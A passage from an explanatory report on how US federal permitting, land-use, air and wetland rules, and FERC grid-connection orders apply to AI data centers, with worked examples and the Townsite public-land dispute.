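The order gave agencies ten days to identify existing exclusions that could help Qualifying Projects. A 2023 law lets one agency adopt another's exclusion, which is much faster than writing a new one. The order also told the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, to coordinate new exclusions. Agencies must still check for unusual circumstances that would make an exclusion inappropriate.

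The council has also rescinded its own NEPA regulations, so each agency now writes its own procedures. On June 24, 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed changes to its NEPA reviews. According to *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift* (Jones, 2026), the changes would add exclusions, limit page counts and cut the average time for an impact statement from about four years to two. They would help few private data centers directly, because Congress has exempted EPA's actions under the Clean Air Act from NEPA.

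#### The 50% presumption

Under NEPA, a loan or other financial assistance isn't a major federal action if the agency lacks sufficient control over how the recipient uses it. The law sets no percentage, but the permitting order directs agencies to presume they lack sufficient control if federal money covers less than half of a project's cost. Agencies would therefore presume that $4.9 billion in federal loans for a $10 billion data center doesn't require NEPA review.

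An agency's share of a project's funding is a poor measure of its control, because loan terms can give an agency that lends 20% of the cost more say over design and operation than one that lends 60%. A president can tell agencies to start from this presumption, but a judge will decide what the statute means. The presumption also covers only funding, so a project may still need review if it requires a wetland permit or a lease of federal land.

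### One timetable for several permits

FAST-41 is a 2015 program that coordinates federal permits for large infrastructure projects. Congress added AI and data storage projects to the eligible sectors in 2022. The Permitting Council, a group of federal agencies, runs the program and posts each project's schedule on a public website.

The permitting order uses two levels of the program. Within 30 days after an agency identifies a Qualifying Project, the council's director may list it as a "transparency project." This makes the project's schedule public. The director must then speed up moving eligible projects to "covered project" status. For a covered project, one agency leads the reviews and the others must follow a common timetable. Opponents have two years to sue over a federal approval, instead of the usual six.

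FAST-41 doesn't fit well with the rest of the order. To become a covered project by the usual route, a project must be subject to NEPA, cost more than $200 million and not already qualify for a shortened review. A data center that uses an exclusion or a streamlined permit may therefore be ineligible, although it needs less coordination among agencies. The program is more useful for a long power line that crosses several agencies' land.

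The Compute Law Blog reports that a dedicated FAST-41 program can save roughly 18 months. That is plausible for a project that would otherwise wait years for an impact statement, but a data center whose only federal permit takes a few months can't save that much time.

### Wetlands and streams

Under the Clean Water Act, a developer needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to put soil or rock into federally protected waters. An individual permit involves public notice and a review of the site. The Corps requested public comment on a Google data center in April 2026 (Federal News Network, *Army Corps reviews Google data center proposal, seeks public input*, 2026). A nationwide permit is faster because the Corps approves a category of low-impact work in advance. The public can't comment on each project that uses one.

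The permitting order gave the Army 180 days to decide whether data centers needed their own nationwide permit. The Army Corps of Engineers instead added them to the examples in an existing permit, Nationwide Permit 39, which covers commercial buildings. Troutman Pepper Locke's *US Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Package* (2026) points out that data centers were already eligible. The change makes their eligibility clearer but doesn't increase the amount of wetland they can fill.

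The permit took effect on March 15, 2026, and lasts five years. Under the conditions the Corps published in the Federal Register (2026), a project can't cause the loss of more than half an acre of protected waters, and the developer must always notify the Corps before starting. If the project destroys more than a tenth of an acre of wetland, the developer usually has to make up for it, for example by restoring wetland elsewhere. The Corps turned down a request to raise the half-acre limit to one acre.

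The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers invited ideas for reducing unnecessary reviews and creating new nationwide permits in *US Army Corps of Engineers seeks public comments on potential future changes*. Lobbyists for AI data centers urged wider use of the permits, according to *Energy, AI groups call for expanding streamlined water permits* (Willson, 2026).

#### Fewer protected waters

The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Sackett v. EPA* has probably saved data center developers more time than the permitting order. The Court limited the Clean Water Act to relatively permanent waters and the wetlands that connect to them at the surface. Many wetlands lost federal protection, so developers can fill them without a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers.

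Willson describes an analysis of 95 Corps documents and permit records from January 2024 to June 2026. The analysis found that at least 26 data centers used streamlined permits and dozens more had no wetlands permit. In Milam County, Texas, the developers of a site of more than 600 acres for OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank withdrew their permit request after EPA told regulators to read the Court's decision more narrowly.

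In October 2026, EPA and the Corps proposed a new definition that would remove more wetlands from federal protection. A lawyer quoted in Bisnow's *EPA Rule Change Speeds Up Wetland Projects* (2026) expects it to save up to a year in some cases. State wetland laws would still apply, and some are much stricter than others.

### Air permits

A grid-connected data center pollutes the air mainly when it runs its backup generators, while one with its own gas turbines pollutes all year. Under the Clean Air Act, a company generally needs a permit, usually from a state or local agency, before it builds a new source of pollution. A "major" source, one whose potential emissions exceed a legal threshold, faces stricter pollution controls and a longer review than a "minor" one.

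The permitting order directed EPA to change its regulations to speed up permits for Qualifying Projects. EPA has issued guidance and proposed several rules, but the main proposals were not yet final in mid-October 2026, according to Jones.

| Subject | What EPA has done | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Construction before a major permit | Guidance in September 2025, proposed rule in May 2026 | Companies can start parts of a site earlier |
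| Public notice of minor permits | Proposed rule in July 2026 | States could decide whether to tell the public |
| Power plants off the grid | Guidance in July 2026 | The Acid Rain Program generally doesn't apply |
| Emergency generators | Clarification in May 2026 | Some can run 50 hours a year to support the grid |
| Operating permits for major sources | Guidance in May 2026 | EPA can finish its review in less than 45 days |

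#### Building before the permit

EPA used to interpret its rules as barring most permanent construction before a company had a major air permit. Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* explains that EPA's September 2025 guidance allows a company to build foundations, structural steel and outside walls before it has the permit. The company still can't install turbines or other polluting equipment, or the foundations and pipes for that equipment.

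The rule that EPA (2026) proposed in May appears to go further. It would let companies build "non-emitting components or structures", including certain cement pads, wiring and piping. EPA distinguishes these from the pollution source itself, according to *EPA Proposes New Rule Clarifying “Begin Actual Construction” under Clean Air Act* (Roth and Fisher, 2026). EPA had planned to finish the rule by September.

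EPA argues that pouring concrete for a wall doesn't cause the air pollution the permit is meant to control. But a state agency may find it hard to refuse a permit, or to demand a different layout, after a company has spent $500 million on a building. This matters most when the building would be useless without its turbines. If it could run on grid power, the company would have less reason to pressure the agency and less to lose from a refusal.

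#### Minor sources and portable turbines

States currently have to notify the public and take comments before they issue minor-source permits. EPA's July proposal would remove that federal requirement. PBS News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark on data* (2026) reports that the change could make it harder for people to find out about planned data centers.

A source counts as "minor" if its emissions are below a legal threshold, so it can still pollute a lot. *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (Harder, 2026) describes a Texas permit that limits nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, to 49.97 tons a year in an area where the threshold is 50. Environmental groups say that companies there are dividing or limiting projects to avoid stricter controls. Limiting a project can be legitimate if the company really keeps its emissions below the threshold. Splitting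 one plant into several permits is harder to defend because its neighbors breathe the combined pollution.

EPA is also considering a rule that could treat some temporary gas turbines as mobile equipment, according to a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. Companies might then avoid the permits that a fixed power plant needs. Elon Musk's xAI is already in court over turbines near the Tennessee–Mississippi border, and the case is partly about whether they count as mobile.

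### Contaminated land and protected species

The permitting order requires EPA to identify contaminated sites that data centers could reuse, and to write guidance within 180 days to speed up their environmental reviews. An old factory site may already have roads and heavy power lines, but it may also come with a large cleanup bill, since federal law can hold a new owner responsible for pollution left by a previous one. Buyers can often avoid that liability by investigating the site before the purchase and taking reasonable steps afterward. EPA can explain these protections in its guidance, but can't use the guidance to waive a cleanup that the law requires.

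The order calls for one broad consultation on how common construction activities over the next ten years could affect protected species. Wildlife officials could then study the effects of activities such as clearing land or laying cable together, instead of starting again for each data center. But agencies are to begin the consultation only after the Interior and Energy departments identify federal sites, so it does little for a project on private land. If that project needs a Corps permit, the Corps still has to check whether the work could affect protected species.

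### *Seven County* and the lawsuits that remain

On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court made it harder to overturn federal approvals under NEPA. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The Surface Transportation Board had approved the railway after producing an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court had thrown out the approval, in part because the board hadn't adequately studied the extra oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage.

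The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent, though three justices gave narrower reasons. The majority held that the board didn't have to study the effects of separate projects, such as oil wells and refineries. It told judges to give agencies substantial deference on how much detail a study needs. A flaw in a study isn't enough to overturn an approval unless the agency might have decided differently without it.

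When the Corps reviews a wetland permit for a data center, it can now decline to study a distant power plant that will supply the electricity with less legal risk than before. It is less clear whether the Corps can decline to study turbines on the same site, because they are arguably part of the same project.

Opponents can still sue on several grounds:

- **No NEPA review.** *Seven County* involved a very long study. If an agency relies on an exclusion or the 50% presumption, it may have no study for the judge to defer to, and the dispute is then over whether the law allowed it to skip one.
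- **Protected species.** Center for Biological Diversity's *Army Corps Sued Again For Failing to Protect Waterways, Endangered Wildlife* (2026) announced a July lawsuit against Nationwide Permit 12, which covers oil and gas pipelines. In 2020, a federal court held that the Corps had to consult wildlife agencies before issuing an earlier version. Troutman Pepper Locke expects that opponents could use the same argument against other nationwide permits.
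- **Air pollution.** Environmental and health groups have already filed the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Joint Comments of Environmental and Public Health Groups* (2026) on EPA's construction proposal, and a lawsuit is likely if EPA adopts it. Since 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Opponents can also petition EPA to object to a plant's operating permit. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process* notes that they keep their full 60 days to do so even if EPA finishes its own review early.

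State environmental laws also still apply, whatever the federal government decides.

### A 300-megawatt site with gas turbines

Suppose a company plans a 300-megawatt AI data center on private land and wants to power it with its own gas turbines. The building and access road would fill part of a protected wetland, and the gas pipeline would cross another. The data center is above 100 megawatts, so it is a Qualifying Project. The turbines also qualify because they mainly serve the data center.

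#### The wetland permits

If the building and road destroy 0.3 acres of wetland, the company can use Nationwide Permit 39. It has to notify the Corps and usually has to replace the lost wetland. The company can generally start if the Corps doesn't respond within 45 days of receiving a complete notice, unless the work might affect protected species or historic sites. If the company needs to fill 0.7 acres, it has to apply for an individual permit or change its design.

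Suppose the pipeline crossing destroys another 0.05 acres. EPA's *Proposed 2026 NWP Summary Chart* (2025) lists a half-acre limit for Nationwide Permit 12 and a notice requirement for losses above a tenth of an acre. The crossing is below both thresholds. Even if the Corps treats the pipeline and the building as one project, the total is 0.35 acres, which is still under half an acre.

If a court strikes down Nationwide Permit 12, Nationwide Permit 39 stays in effect because the Corps issued each permit as a separate action. The company could then either apply for a different permit for the pipeline or drill under the wetland without filling it.

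#### The air permit

Running all year, the turbines would produce about 2.6 million megawatt-hours. With modern burners but no other controls, they might emit 0.3 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, or about 390 tons a year. Catalytic equipment in the exhaust could cut this to about 110 tons.

In an area that meets federal air standards, the threshold for simple gas turbines is normally 250 tons. The catalytic equipment would therefore make the site a minor source, as long as its other pollutants and backup generators didn't push it over a threshold. In the Texas area with the 50-ton threshold, the site would be a major source with or without the equipment.

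| | Lower-impact design | Higher-impact design |
|---|---|---|
| Wetland filled for the building and road | 0.3 acres | 0.7 acres |
| Corps permit | Nationwide Permit 39 | Individual permit |
| Public comment on the Corps permit | No | Yes |
| NEPA review of the site | No, the Corps reviewed the nationwide permit in advance | Yes |
| Nitrogen oxides per year | About 110 tons | About 390 tons |
| Air permit | Minor source | Major source |
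| Likely value of FAST-41 | Little | Some |

If the state followed EPA's guidance, the company could build the computer halls for the higher-impact design while it waited for the air permit, but not the turbines or their foundations. How much of the lower-impact design it can build early depends on the state's own rules for minor sources.

The guidance that EPA (2026) announced in July would keep the turbines out of the Acid Rain Program as long as they weren't connected to the public grid. If the company later connected them to sell spare power, it would have to check again whether the program applied to them.

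#### Federal funding and later expansion

If the project cost $12 billion and the Energy Department guaranteed a $2 billion loan, the federal share would be about 17%. The department would presume that the guarantee didn't require a NEPA review. With the higher-impact design, the Corps would still have to review its own permit.

Suppose the company used the lower-impact design and wanted to add a second building two years later, filling another 0.3 acres. If the Corps considered both buildings part of one project, the total would exceed half an acre, and Nationwide Permit 39 wouldn't cover the expansion. The company would have a better case for separate permits if each building could operate without the other.

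## Building data centers on federal land

To build a data center on federal land, a company needs the government's consent to use the land as well as the usual permits, and that consent usually requires a NEPA review. But the company can get a very large site from a single owner and may avoid local zoning.

In the permitting order, the administration promises to use "federally owned land and resources" for data centers (quoted in Our Public Lands & Waters' *Bureau of Land Management Approves First-Ever AI Data Center on Public Lands*, 2026). But a president can't give companies land by order, so each department has to use powers Congress has already granted.

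| Land | Usual way to make it available | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department sites | Long-term lease | Atomic Energy Act and Department of Energy Organization Act |
| Military bases | "Enhanced use" lease, for up to 50 years | Section 2667 of title 10 of the US Code |
| Public land under the Bureau of Land Management | Right-of-way or lease (which one a data center needs is in dispute) | Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976 |

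### Energy Department sites

The Energy Department holds large areas that the government acquired for nuclear weapons and research. Before leasing any of it, officials have to consider whether the department needs the land, how contaminated it is, and how a project would affect the environment, nearby communities and tribes. Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026) warn in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* that building on federal land may be too slow and difficult to meet the industry's needs.

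In April 2025, the department asked companies for information that would help it choose among 16 possible sites. That July, the Department of Energy selected four:

- Idaho National Laboratory
- the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee
- the former Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky, which enriched uranium
- the Savannah River Site in South Carolina

At the time, the department thought it might choose developers by the end of the year, according to Bisnow's *Energy Department Identifies Federal Land For Data Centers, Power Plants*. It asked for proposals for Idaho, Oak Ridge and Savannah River in September 2025, and for Paducah later (Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025)). It chose developers for Savannah River and Paducah in July 2026, a year after it selected the sites.

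| | Savannah River | Paducah |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Amentum | Brookfield Asset Management |
| Date announced | July 20, 2026 | July 29, 2026 |
| Size of the data center | 1 gigawatt | 1.8 gigawatts |
| Power on the site | 2 gigawatts of generation | Natural gas plant and batteries |

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the Savannah River project for the Energy Department, chose Amentum only to negotiate a phased lease (NNSA, 2026). The generating capacity would be twice what the data center would use (World Nuclear News, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026). That is a lot for backup alone, so the developer may be leaving room to expand.

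The Paducah project would cost $100 billion, according to *US To Build $100 Billion AI Data Centre* (Pandey, 2026). That is about $56 billion for each of its 1.8 gigawatts, so the total probably includes the chips as well as the buildings and power plant. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, that much power could run about 1.4 million H200s. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) predicts about 8,000 construction jobs but only 600 permanent ones.

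These would be among the largest data centers in the world, but neither July announcement marked the start of construction. A developer that was still negotiating its lease in July 2026 has little chance of reaching full capacity by the end of 2027, the deadline in Biden's revoked order.

### Military bases

Section 2667 lets the military lease out land that it wants to keep but doesn't currently need. The tenant has to pay at least fair market value, but it can pay partly in services, such as repairing buildings or supplying electricity to the base.

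The Army has sought developers for data centers at Fort Hood and Fort Bliss in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Under the terms Doran and colleagues describe, the developer pays for the data center, builds it and runs it for up to 50 years. It also has to complete a NEPA review and a report on the condition of the land, allow inspections, and restore the site when the lease ends. The Air Force offered more than 3,000 acres at five other bases in October 2025.

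The statute also requires that the military be able to revoke a lease at any time, unless the department's secretary decides that omitting this power would serve national defense or the public interest. Banks are unlikely to lend billions of dollars for a data center that the Army could close at will, so developers will probably insist on leases without this power.

### The first approval on public land

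The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), part of the Interior Department, manages about 245 million acres, mostly in the West. In June 2026, it approved its first data center, the Townsite project in Boulder City, Nevada. A BLM spokesperson confirmed in July that Townsite was the only data center with an approved right-of-way (Solis, 2026, *Boulder City Council seeks to stop data center on BLM land*).

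A right-of-way is permission to use public land for a particular purpose. The developer, Townsite Solar 2, had one from 2023 for a solar farm that it never built. In November 2025, it asked the Bureau of Land Management to let it put a data center there instead. It also proposed a data center on city land, but the city's planning commission rejected that proposal.

On June 26, BLM amended the right-of-way without writing a new rule, taking public comments or preparing a new environmental review. It relied on a "determination of NEPA adequacy", a document in which an agency concludes that an earlier study covers a new proposal. BLM reasoned that the two projects would use the same site and take about as long to build. It also said both involved structures that were "visually geometric and less than 30 feet in height", a description that Heatmap's *How the Trump Administration Turned a Solar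 Farm Into a Data Center* notes would also fit a grocery store.

The differences are easier to see in the figures that opponents took from the project documents for the Center for Biological Diversity's *Notice of Appeal and Petition for Stay* (2026):

| | Solar farm | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Produces up to 19 megawatts | Uses 167 megawatts |
| Main structures | Solar panels | Four buildings of 300,000 square feet each |
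| Batteries | Up to 35 megawatts | 70 megawatts |
| Construction time | 12 months | Up to 18 months |
| Water to control dust during construction | 8 million gallons in total | 500,000 gallons a day |

At that rate, builders of the data center would use the solar farm's entire construction supply in 16 days. BLM answered that the water would be treated wastewater that the city now leaves to evaporate. That is reasonable if the city provides the water, but the city is fighting the project. Otherwise, the developer would buy water from commercial sources within 50 miles.

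#### The appeals

In July, Boulder City, the Center for Biological Diversity and the Sierra Club appealed to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a panel of administrative judges inside the Interior Department. The two environmental groups cited *Seven County*, the Supreme Court decision that generally helps developers. The Court had told agencies to focus on the project in front of them, and the groups argued that BLM had studied a different project.

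On September 1, the board suspended the approval until it decides the appeals. It found that the opponents were likely to win because a data center differs from a solar farm in design, function, energy use and environmental effects, according to the law firm Beatty Wozniak's *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026). The board also criticized BLM for describing both construction periods as 12 to 18 months, which hid a 50% increase.

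Weeks later, BLM itself asked a judge to set aside the approval so that it could reconsider the application, according to Groetzinger (2026) in *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?*, an article for the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation advocacy group. On December 2, KSBY's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026) still described the project as proposed and disputed.

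### The search for more land

The Interior Department is also looking for sites. In September 2026, the Washington Sun reported that department leaders had told the Bureau of Land Management's state directors to list public land suitable for data centers. The directors had three days, and officials called the work a "top priority", according to the summary in *The AI Boom Comes for America's Public Lands* (2026), from the advocacy newsletter Our Public Lands & Waters.

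Three days is enough to find flat land near power lines on a map, but not to check it for water, protected species or competing uses. BLM would have to make those checks later, and it has fewer people to make them. A former official told the Washington Sun that almost half the jobs in BLM's offices in one state were vacant.

Companies have been making proposals too. By late October, BLM had received at least 16 more applications for data centers, according to Groetzinger. Two are in Idaho:

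- **Near Twin Falls.** The proposed campus would cover 3,700 acres, about 40 times the area of the Townsite project. BLM was reportedly considering approving it.
- **Near Boise.** A company called Rhea Data has applied to build four million square feet of data center space with a gas power plant (Dawson (2026), in *4 million square foot data center proposed on public land near Boise*).

An application costs far less than a data center, so many of these projects may never get built.

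### Does a data center need a lease?

Even if BLM does a full environmental study next time, it will face an objection to its use of rights-of-way. The Federal Land Policy and Management Act lists what rights-of-way are for: water systems, pipelines, electricity generation and transmission, communications, roads and railroads. The list doesn't mention data centers, but it ends with a general category for other "systems or facilities which are in the public interest".

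The Center for Western Priorities argues that a data center doesn't fit this category because it mainly benefits private industry. It says BLM should lease the land under section 302 of the act, as it does for marinas, farms and equipment yards. Groetzinger adds that no court has applied the general category to a data center on public land, and that BLM hasn't formally decided whether the law allows data centers there.

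The point about private benefit is not very strong, since private companies also own most of the pipelines and solar farms that use rights-of-way. The statute's wording is a better argument. Its general category covers facilities that "require rights-of-way over, upon, under, or through such lands", and most of the listed examples carry something from one place to another, whereas a data center can stand on any large piece of land with enough power.

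The case for requiring a lease seems stronger than the case for allowing a right-of-way, because a data center for AI mainly does calculations, and sending the results is a small part of its work. BLM's own leasing rules also cover industrial and commercial uses, including those that can't get a right-of-way. The government could reply that a data center is a communications facility, since the act covers systems that send or receive electronic signals and BLM already grants rights-of-way for cell towers. A judge wouldn't have to defer to BLM's reading of the act.

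Neither the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) nor the developer has addressed this argument in its main public statement. BLM's *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* describes the approval as consistent with the permitting order, but an executive order can't add to the uses a statute allows. KUNC's *This city said no to data centers, but the feds approved* (2026) quotes the developer as saying that it "respects and has followed the processes in place".

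Leases give the public and rival companies more chance to take part. BLM normally has to publish a notice, take comments and let other companies bid, although it can negotiate with a single company in some cases. Leasing would therefore take longer than amending an old right-of-way, but it wouldn't keep data centers off public land.

The dispute could continue for some time. Boulder City argues in its appeal that data centers don't fit the purposes of rights-of-way, but the board based its September order on the environmental review. If BLM withdraws the approval, the board may never rule on the city's argument. Congress could settle the question with a new law, as it did for geothermal energy in 1970 by creating a leasing system.

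### What a company risks

A developer that loses its approval for a data center on federal land loses the right to be there. It might have to remove its buildings and restore the land, and it probably couldn't make the government pay for the loss. It could move the servers elsewhere, but they would lose value while idle. By contrast, if a court strikes down a wetland permit for a data center on private land, the developer still owns the site and can redesign the project.

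*First of its kind public Nevada data center halted over review concerns* reports that the Townsite developer planned to invest about $3 billion, start construction in early 2027 and open in the second quarter of 2028. The board stopped the project before construction, so the developer has probably lost mainly time and the money it spent on planning.

A company that had already started building would be in a much worse position. If it had borrowed $1 billion at 8%, each year of delay would cost it $80 million in interest alone. It also couldn't count on the board to let work continue just to spare it those losses. In the Townsite case, the board treated the developer's potential losses as a temporary delay and gave them little weight.

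Beatty Wozniak advises companies and lenders to allow 12 to 24 months for an appeal. A 24-month appeal, counted from July 2026, would end after the Townsite data center's planned opening. The Townsite appeal may go faster because the board agreed to expedite it, according to News From The States.

A right-of-way can also expire while the data center is still in use. The Townsite grant lasts 27.5 years, but the developer expects to run the data center for at least 50, so it would need a later administration to renew the grant.

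Waiting for the appeal period to end gives a developer only limited protection. Opponents generally have 30 days to appeal to the Interior Department's board, but they can sue in federal court for years afterward. The shorter deadline for lawsuits under FAST-41 could therefore make that program more valuable on federal land than on private land. A full environmental study would also make an approval easier to defend, but it wouldn't help if a court decided that the company needed a lease, so a cautious developer would request a lease from the start.

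## Electricity supply and state and local approval

Utilities, state regulators and local governments make most of the decisions about electricity supply and zoning for data centers on private land. A project with every federal permit it needs can still wait years for electricity, or never open because it loses a zoning vote. The president can influence the power supply through the Energy Department, which has emergency powers over power plants. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the other important federal agency, regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity.

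### The energy orders of 2025

Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, in Executive Order 14156, and told agencies to use emergency procedures to approve energy projects. The Interior Department then said it would finish some environmental reviews in 14 or 28 days. The order defines energy to include oil, gas, coal, uranium, geothermal and hydropower, but not wind or solar. A data center benefits if its power plant or gas pipeline needs one of these approvals, but the order doesn't give it a grid connection.

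Executive Order 14262, an April 2025 order on grid reliability, directs the Energy Secretary to use section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act more quickly and systematically. That section lets the secretary order a power plant to run in an emergency. An emergency order that conflicts with environmental rules lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright has used this power to keep old plants from closing. In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to shut, Wright ordered it to stay available, and has renewed the order repeatedly. Campbell can produce about 1,400 megawatts, more than four 300-megawatt data centers would use. A region with more supply has less reason to turn new customers away, though data centers still need power lines to connect them. Campbell's owner put the net cost at $80 million by the end of September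 2025, and FERC allowed it to recover such costs from customers across much of the Midwest.

During a winter storm in January 2026, the department also used section 202(c) to authorize grid operators to have data centers run their backup generators.

Trump signed four orders on nuclear power on May 23, 2025. One directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Another directs the Energy Department to treat AI data centers at its sites as critical defense facilities, where appropriate, and to get an advanced reactor running at one of its sites within 30 months. These orders could matter a great deal for data centers in the 2030s, but they do little for one that needs power in 2027, because a reactor still has to be built after it is licensed. The last two large reactors completed in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took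 more than ten years to build.

### What the Energy Secretary asked FERC to do

A developer normally asks the local utility for a grid connection. Engineers then study whether existing lines and substations can carry the added demand. If not, the data center has to wait for upgrades. Developers often ask several utilities about the same project, which adds data centers that nobody will build to the queue.

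The problem is worst in the territory of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites a PJM forecast that peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts from 2024 to 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 gigawatts of that growth. The utility AES Ohio expects its peak demand to nearly triple by 2032.

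In October 2025, Wright proposed that FERC set national rules for connecting large users, which the industry calls "large loads". The secretary may legally propose rules to FERC, but FERC decides whether to adopt them. In 2018, it rejected an earlier secretary's proposal to support coal and nuclear plants. Wright asked for final action by April 30, 2026, according to the advocacy group ACEG (2026). Two weeks before that date, FERC announced it would act in June.

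On June 18, 2026, FERC issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates. Each operator had to either justify its tariff (the published terms and prices of its service) or explain how to fix it. The table is based on White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*.

| | Wright's proposal | FERC's June 2026 orders |
|---|---|---|
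| Form | One national rule | Six orders to regional grid operators |
| Size of customer | 20 megawatts or more | 50 megawatts or more, connected above 69 kilovolts |
| What FERC would regulate | The connection of large users to interstate transmission lines | How operators study the transmission service that supplies them |
| Cost of grid upgrades | The large user pays 100% | A guaranteed minimum payment |

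FERC's six show cause orders did not themselves change any tariff (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC stopped short of what the administration wanted but put the grid operators on a "short leash".

FERC wants operators to finish each study in 60 to 90 days, down from about nine months in some cases. Developers would still have to wait for substations to be built, so another FERC proposal may help them more. Operators would offer temporary service to data centers that agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. For example, a 300-megawatt data center with large batteries could open before the upgrades were finished if it could cut its demand to 200 megawatts during a heat wave.

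### The objection from the states

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, and leaves retail sales to the states. A data center that buys electricity from its local utility is a retail customer, but Wright argued that its connection to a high-voltage interstate line is part of transmission. National Law Review's *FERC "Show Cause Orders" Seek to Accelerate Large Load Interconnections* (2026) describes this as a proposal for federal jurisdiction over all large-load connections to FERC-regulated lines. State regulators objected because FERC had not historically regulated such connections.

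FERC avoided most of this dispute by regulating the utility's side of the arrangement. A utility that serves a data center also needs transmission service to bring in the power, and FERC clearly regulates that service. In its order to PJM, FERC said states would continue to regulate:

- the terms on which a large user buys electricity
- which companies may sell it
- where the data center goes and how its owner builds it

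FERC's theory is strong for studies of the transmission system, but it weakens the more a federal tariff determines what the data center itself must do or pay. Opponents may still challenge it. One commissioner invited the states to say if they thought FERC had gone too far. Another, David LaCerte, warned that FERC would use more of its power "if our hand is forced".

In October 2026, FERC applied the same boundary when it rejected a proposal by the grid operator PJM to cut power during supply shortages to large users that hadn't brought matching new generation. FERC said the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). The decision left the issue largely to the states (SEJ, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026).

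Five operators had filed reforms by November 19 (Patel (2026), *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland (2026), *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Studying them together makes sense because a plant next to a data center can reduce the need for new power lines. But FERC said a study for a large user should take no more than a quarter of that time. FERC still has to decide whether to accept the plans.

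### Who pays for new lines

Utilities have traditionally spread the cost of grid upgrades among all their customers, as the law firm Perkins Coie notes. Suppose a new 300-megawatt data center needs $400 million of upgrades. The utility recovers 12% of that, or $48 million, each year to cover its financing, taxes, maintenance and wear. Its other customers have a combined peak demand of 2,700 megawatts, of which a typical household accounts for 3 kilowatts.

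| Arrangement | Data center pays per year | Other customers pay per year | Typical household pays per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers share the cost by peak demand | $4.8 million | $43.2 million | $48 |
| The data center pays for its upgrades | $48 million | $0 | $0 |
| Customers share the cost, but the data center never opens | $0 | $48 million | $53 |
| The data center never opens but owes 80% under a contract | $38.4 million | $9.6 million | $11 |

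The first row overstates the harm to households, because the data center would also help pay for the existing grid. If that grid costs $270 million a year, the data center's 10% share would save the other customers $27 million, and the household would pay an extra $18 instead of $48. Where the grid has spare capacity and needs few upgrades, a new data center can lower other customers' bills.

The third row covers what FERC calls the "no-show" problem. Under FERC's June orders, the utility would guarantee a minimum payment toward the upgrades and back it with financial security. FERC approved a similar agreement between the Pennsylvania utility PECO and Amazon in November 2025, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026).

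If the utility guarantees payment and ends up owing $48 million, state regulators decide whether it collects the money from the data center or from all its customers, so the guarantee doesn't determine what households pay. Consumer advocates from five states complain that FERC's order to PJM doesn't address how to divide the cost of network upgrades (Howland 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

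In July 2025, Ohio regulators required new data centers above 25 megawatts in AEP Ohio's territory to pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This protects households from paying for grid capacity built for data centers that never open, and discourages developers from requesting power they may never use.

### Who pays for new power plants

Households can face higher power prices even when data centers pay for their own lines. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to about $333 for 2027–28. A household that needs 3 kilowatts at peak would pay $365 a year at the full auction price, up from $32. Data centers are a major reason for the increase, though plant closures and changes to the auction rules also contributed. Every customer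 pays the higher price, including those who live nowhere near a data center.

The White House's energy council intervened in PJM's market in January 2026 to get new plants built and have technology companies pay for them, according to Dallas Express. PJM planned a "backstop" purchase of power supplies, with offers due from September 30. It then postponed the purchase because FERC had approved only part of the plan, with cost allocation as the main concern (Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). In October, the Energy Department urged PJM to track which data centers were late, smaller than planned or canceled, so that the customers responsible for new plants would pay for them (Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

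### The companies' pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed an agreement at the White House on their power costs, according to POWER Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), companies promise to:

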